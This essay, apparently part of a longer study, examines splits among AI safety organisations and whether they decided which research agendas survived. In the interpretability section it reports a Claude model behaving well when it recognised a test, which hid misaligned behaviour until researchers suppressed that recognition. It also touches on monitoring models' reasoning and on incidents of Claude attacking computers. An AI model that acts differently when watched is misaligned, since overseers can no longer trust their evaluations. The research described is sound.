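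The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds support in the *Journal*'s account for both strategy and personal conflict as causes. Both played a part, and they were connected. OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safer project that comes close to building AGI first. During the talks with Microsoft, Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not block this. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Roose reports that Amodei believed Altman had given in, or had never asked, and had then lied about it. The dispute was about safety strategy, but Amodei couldn't settle it by discussion because he didn't believe what Altman told him.

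Klepper and Thompson leave this problem out by assuming that managers report their beliefs honestly. In their example of failed persuasion, a manager's colleagues don't know how good her evidence is. Distrust is a simpler reason for persuasion to fail. If the fifth manager in the invented example decided that her colleagues were lying to her, she would again want nine safety workers out of ten. The firm's plan would then be 3.4 safety workers, her disagreement 5.6, and the loss about 31 instead of 16, although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

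The most likely explanation is therefore that Amodei's group had a real disagreement with OpenAI about strategy, and that distrust made it intolerable. Strategy alone does not easily explain why he stayed for three years after the plan to sell AGI. But Klepper and Thompson note that waiting has value, because a disagreement may shrink. Leaving had also become easier by 2020, because GPT-3 had established the group's reputation with investors.

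Neither account reports that Altman offered Amodei the safety veto while keeping Brockman. Amodei's answer to such an offer would have shown which issue mattered more to him.

### Did the leavers do different work?

If a split is about strategy, the people who leave should go on to do something different. Anthropic's founders did at first. According to Roose, Amodei imagined a safety research lab of about 50 people in 2021, and the company released no chatbot to the public for its first two years.

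After that the two companies grew more alike. Anthropic now has thousands of employees and competes with OpenAI for the same customers. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, was disturbed that decisions needed such a strong case if they risked letting the company fall behind.

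Competition can push sincere people towards the same products, so this convergence doesn't show that the founders were insincere in 2020. Their actions while they had the most freedom are better evidence of what they wanted, and those actions favour the strategic explanation. They also fit Thompson and Chen's variant, in which the leavers carry on with the old plan, here a research lab, while the parent turns to products. Amodei rejects part of that reading. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that his group had not left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialization, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the question was how to commercialize, but Roose's sources remember him resenting the decision to do so.

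The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic took OpenAI's main technical idea with them. In 2017 Amodei had argued in a 26-page internal essay that machine intelligence mostly depends on scale, and both companies built ever larger language models. The two sides disagreed about how to handle the technology and who could be trusted with it.

### OpenCog, Musk and MIRI

OpenCog's break with SIAI was mostly strategic. Goertzel did the same work before and after the break, but a new president took the institute in another direction, so Thompson and Chen's variant fits the case almost exactly. The new president's arrival also matches one of the five regularities. Goertzel had very little to lose by leaving because OpenCog already existed, so a small disagreement was enough to cause the split.

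Musk's break fits the theory worst. He quarreled with OpenAI's other founders over who would control the company they all wanted. Klepper and Thompson take each manager's influence as given, so their model can't describe a fight over influence. Musk later founded xAI, which does much the same work as OpenAI, as one would expect if he had left over power. But Sutskever and Brockman thought one man's control of AGI would be dangerous in itself, so for them control was also a question of strategy.

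The MIRI researchers who studied idealized agents left in 2024 to continue that work after the institute stopped making it a priority. Nothing in MIRI's account suggests a personal quarrel. This split is the clearest example of people leaving to continue a plan that their organization was giving up. Few people outside the field noticed it.

### Where the theory fits poorly

In Klepper and Thompson's model, managers all want a valuable firm and disagree only about how to build one. People in a nonprofit or a company with a mission may also disagree about the goal itself. If one founder thinks elected governments should control AGI and another would leave it to the market, evidence about which plan works best will not resolve their disagreement.

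Car makers also learn fairly soon from sales figures whether customers like a car, but nobody can learn that way whether a plan for AGI is safe, and the first clear signal might be a disaster. In the model, clearer signals make a spin-off happen earlier but don't change the chance that one ever happens. Unclear evidence would therefore let a disagreement last for years, as it did at OpenAI, without making a split less likely.

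The model also leaves out Hirschman's point that some people can't fully escape an organization by leaving it. Someone who quits an AI company for fear of a catastrophe gives up any influence over it and may add another competitor to the race. Such a person should leave only if

Δᵢ² ≥ k + r,

where r is the harm that leaving does to the mission. Anthropic's founders and their critics disagree mainly about the size of r.

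The theory also can't show that the people who left were right. Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissident has the better evidence, and they admit that the success of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model". Their model measures success by the value of the firm. Anthropic's high valuation suggests that its founders knew how to build a valuable company, but it is weak evidence of whether they were right about safety.

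## Did the splits decide which research agendas survived?

A split can save a research agenda by giving it a new organization, or end it by taking away the people who understood it. But the organizations with the most money and computing power may have decided which agendas survived, regardless of the splits. Or the surviving agendas may have lasted because they suited deep learning.

If splits decided which agendas survived, an agenda should have declined in the organization its researchers left. If funding did, a well-funded agenda should have lasted even when it produced little. If the rise of deep learning did, research on other kinds of AI should have shrunk even in organizations that didn't split.

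### Hand-designed cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a plan for a whole mind that sets out which parts it needs, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and how they share information. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog is the architecture that went through a split, when SIAI lost interest in it around 2010.

Goertzel later raised far more money than SIAI had ever given him. His blockchain project, SingularityNET, sold about $36 million of its tokens in December 2017, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by mid-2022. Some of the proceeds paid for its online marketplace, and the total was small compared with a frontier lab's budget. Still, eight years after the sale, OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, was only an early test version.

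Soar, one of the best-known academic cognitive architectures, had no comparable split. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon started it in the early 1980s, and John Laird has kept developing it at the University of Michigan. Scientists use it to model human thought and to control robots, but no frontier lab builds its main models on it. Cognitive architectures therefore lost ground with or without a split among their developers.

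SIAI dropped OpenCog two years before deep learning took off, so deep learning can't explain that decision, but it does explain why no rich company picked OpenCog up afterwards. Even Goertzel's former colleague Shane Legg chose machines that learn when he co-founded DeepMind. Some of the old approach has returned in today's AI agents, which often combine a trained language model with a memory store, tools and a planning routine that programmers designed by hand.

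### The mathematics of idealized agents

MIRI was the main organization doing research on idealized agents. It made this work its priority in 2013, when deep learning was already overtaking other approaches to AI, and donors kept it going for another decade.

Small donors cut back first. Timelines records that MIRI's year-end fundraiser raised $2.5 million in 2017, about $952,000 in 2018 and about $601,000 in 2019. MIRI's suggested reasons included lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in US tax law and its own secrecy, which made its research harder to judge. Large donors more than made up the difference. In May 2021 MIRI announced a gift of about $4.4 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, along with the anonymous supporter's much larger gift.

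MIRI was not short of money when Scott Garrabrant's team left in June 2024. MIRI said AI had advanced so fast that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer expected the team's kind of research to produce significant results in time. Its leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status but raise its own funds. They decided against both. By mid-2026 MIRI was covering jobs and privacy on its news channel and had helped promote the cinema release of the documentary *The AI Doc*.

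The agenda had lost its backing inside MIRI before the team left, so the split was a result of its decline, though it probably made that decline worse. The researchers had to look for grants, and a network that applied on behalf of several of them got relatively little. In September 2025, about 620 people worked at organizations doing technical AI safety research, according to a rough count based mostly on organizations' websites. Only about eight of them were at groups devoted mainly to idealized agents. The count missed people working alone, as many of MIRI's former researchers now do, so the true number is higher but still small.

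### Training from human preferences

It is hard to write down exactly what makes an answer good, but easy to say which of two answers is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and two colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train an AI system from such comparisons:

1. The system makes two attempts at a task, A and B, and a person picks the better one.
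2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score r. It sets the scores so that the chance of a person preferring A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%.
3. The system practises to raise its score, and people compare more of its attempts.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. Five years later OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT.

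Of the six researchers who developed the method, Amodei and Tom Brown left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Christiano left to found ARC. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, while Legg stayed at DeepMind. OpenAI still used the method to build its most popular product after three of its inventors had left, and Anthropic and Google trained their chatbots with it too. This suggests that splits did not decide whether this agenda survived.

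Anthropic did change the method. In December 2022 it published a version in which a model replaces many of the human judgements by comparing answers using a list of written principles. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's researchers now also try to work out the ideal persona for Claude and train the model to have it.

Preference training survived because it makes products people want to use, which isn't the same as solving alignment. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow situations.

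### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a neural network to work out what it is doing. Chris Olah led an early interpretability team at OpenAI, then left with Amodei's group and co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability one of its main research programmes.

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after Anthropic's founders left. In the spring of 2024, more than three years after the split, the two companies were doing nearly the same work. Both used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of millions. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one recognizable idea, such as a city or a type of coding error. Anthropic published its results for one of its Claude models in May, and OpenAI published its results for GPT-4 about two weeks later.

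Interpretability research had also spread well beyond both companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University. The field no longer depended on any single organization.

Then two of the richest teams gave up on interpretability's most ambitious goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thought it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks from the start. For example, it had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they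 mostly didn't.

A case from Anthropic helped persuade them that partial understanding could be enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything the team got from sparse autoencoders.

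Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full account of how networks work but now favours research likely to help within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider this reliable enough to be the main defence.

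The models had changed too. Safety staff catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing anything down, so this method catches less. Investigators of real incidents, including attacks by Claude on other people's computers, also need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic changed course because of a split. They have different owners and histories, and both could afford to continue the old programme, yet they moved in the same direction within about a year of each other. The two changes weren't independent, because the DeepMind researchers cite Lindsey's work as an example to follow. That kind of influence differs from a schism because it works best when researchers keep reading one another's papers.

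Departures may still have hurt OpenAI. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been talking to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about a partnership or an acquisition. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

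Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer or copying itself to a new one. ARC ran some of the first such tests on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. METR, which separated from ARC later that year, also measures progress more generally. It records how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

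ARC and METR make a useful comparison because they came from one organization, knew the same donors and parted on good terms. In the 2025 count, METR had 31 technical staff and ARC had four. The split can't explain the difference, since both went through it. Companies and governments wanted to know what current models could do, and METR could tell them, while ARC was working on a theory that might not produce useful results for years. ARC also needed fewer people, so its size somewhat understates its success.

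Governments became major employers in this field. Britain put an initial £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute, which had about 50 technical staff in the 2025 count. The United States also founded an institute, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. Companies also run their own tests. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a company team studies what its models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

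Independence probably helped METR recruit and raise money. But the tests existed before the separation, and demand for them would have grown anyway once companies promised to add safeguards when models reached certain abilities.

### Where Superalignment's researchers went

OpenAI started Superalignment, the safety team that Sutskever and Leike led, in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its best-known experiment, Collin Burns and colleagues imitated this situation with existing models by letting a weak model teach a strong one. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model closed:

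share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model scores 81% after learning from the teacher's imperfect answers. It has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, or 70%. In the real experiment, a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, which reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result was encouraging, but it may not hold when people are the teachers, because a weak model makes different mistakes from a person.

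Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised the team. This agenda suited deep learning and belonged to one of the richest AI companies, but the company's wealth mattered less than how much its leaders would spend on the agenda.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the team's work into its wider research effort, according to Fortune (2024). That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left AGI safety research at OpenAI, including Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already left, estimated that the number of people doing such work there had fallen from about 30 to 16.

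Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning and said his new team would work on weak models teaching strong ones, supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, and automating alignment research. Superalignment had worked on the same topics. Schulman followed him that summer but left after about six months. By January 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues, Wu was also at Anthropic, and William Saunders, another former Superalignment member, was at METR.

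OpenAI continued alignment research but repeatedly reorganized it. In September 2024 it created a "mission alignment" team to promote its goal of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other jobs. That team had a different purpose from Superalignment, so its end is weak evidence about the technical work.

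Superalignment is probably the case where an earlier split mattered most. Its researchers needed access to frontier models, which very few employers could offer. Anthropic, which existed because of the 2020–21 split, gave them somewhere to continue. Without it, some would have gone to Google DeepMind, but others might have stayed at OpenAI or left the field.

### What the publication counts measure

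Safety research was growing before Anthropic existed. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the field's publications and found a significant increase from 2015 onwards. The increase began soon after deep learning took off and before most of the splits among frontier labs.

Growth then became much faster. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at major AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences grew about threefold over that period, but safety's share of their papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share on AI ethics, which covers present harms such as biased software, stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety had moved from the margins into ordinary computer science, with about 97% of safety papers appearing at mainstream conferences and only 63 at the three that specialize in ethics.

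This study doesn't divide safety papers among the five agendas. Conference counts also overrepresent experiments on current models, because MIRI published much of its mathematics on its own website and forums, and kept some of it secret. The counts therefore show that safety research grew, but are weaker evidence that theory shrank.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 conference papers for terms used in either field, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, according to the terms in that author's papers. Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp.

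That figure probably overstates the division. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. All three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration involving a mixed author, but mixed authors made up 51% of the network. A fairer summary is that specialists in safety and ethics seldom write papers together, while about half of the regular authors do some of both.

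Even so, the gap between safety and ethics is one of the widest in the field, and no single organization's split created it. The two groups came from different disciplines and disagreed about which harms to prioritize. To test the effect of a split, someone could use the same method to compare how often OpenAI and Anthropic researchers wrote papers together and cited one another before and after 2021.

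### Splits, money or deep learning?

Of the three explanations, deep learning accounts best for the broad pattern. Preference training, interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities all deal with trained networks, and all three grew. In the 2025 count, organizations classed under interpretability had about 120 people, and those classed under testing had about 100. The first number is too high because it includes all of Anthropic's safety researchers, but both are far above the eight or so people working on idealized agents. Hand-designed architectures stayed marginal whether there was a split, as at OpenCog, or not, as with Soar.

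The effect of money is hard to separate from that of deep learning, because companies became rich by making deep learning work. The funding was certainly unequal. In May 2021, MIRI announced donations to it of nearly $20 million, and Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent MIRI's whole income for 2020, about $6.4 million, in around eight hours.

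But MIRI's work on idealized agents ended because deep learning was moving so fast that MIRI's leaders stopped believing the work would be ready in time, not because money ran short. Theory requires salaries but almost no computers, and MIRI could afford the salaries. Money did affect how long the agenda lasted, because Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, when deep learning had been ahead for eight years. Money also determined the size of the agendas that grew, and a lack of computing power held back Superalignment even though OpenAI had plenty.

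The splits mostly changed where people worked and who was in charge. Preference training and interpretability continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither agenda's survival depended on the split. Still, Anthropic's existence made interpretability less vulnerable to one company's decisions and gave Superalignment's researchers somewhere to go. If OpenAI had been the only company with frontier models in 2024, its neglect of the Superalignment team might have ended that team's research.

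Ambitious interpretability doesn't fit any of the three explanations neatly. It dealt with deep learning, its researchers had rich employers, and a split had not harmed it. But those researchers cut it back because the results disappointed them and they wanted work that would be useful soon. The DeepMind team gives special weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away, and Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on idealized agents for a similar reason.

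An agenda that helps with today's models has a large advantage when people expect AGI soon, whether or not it will work on much smarter models. The DeepMind researchers accept that more ambitious methods might succeed with enough time and investment and don't want everyone else to stop trying them, but few other employers have the money to fund that work.
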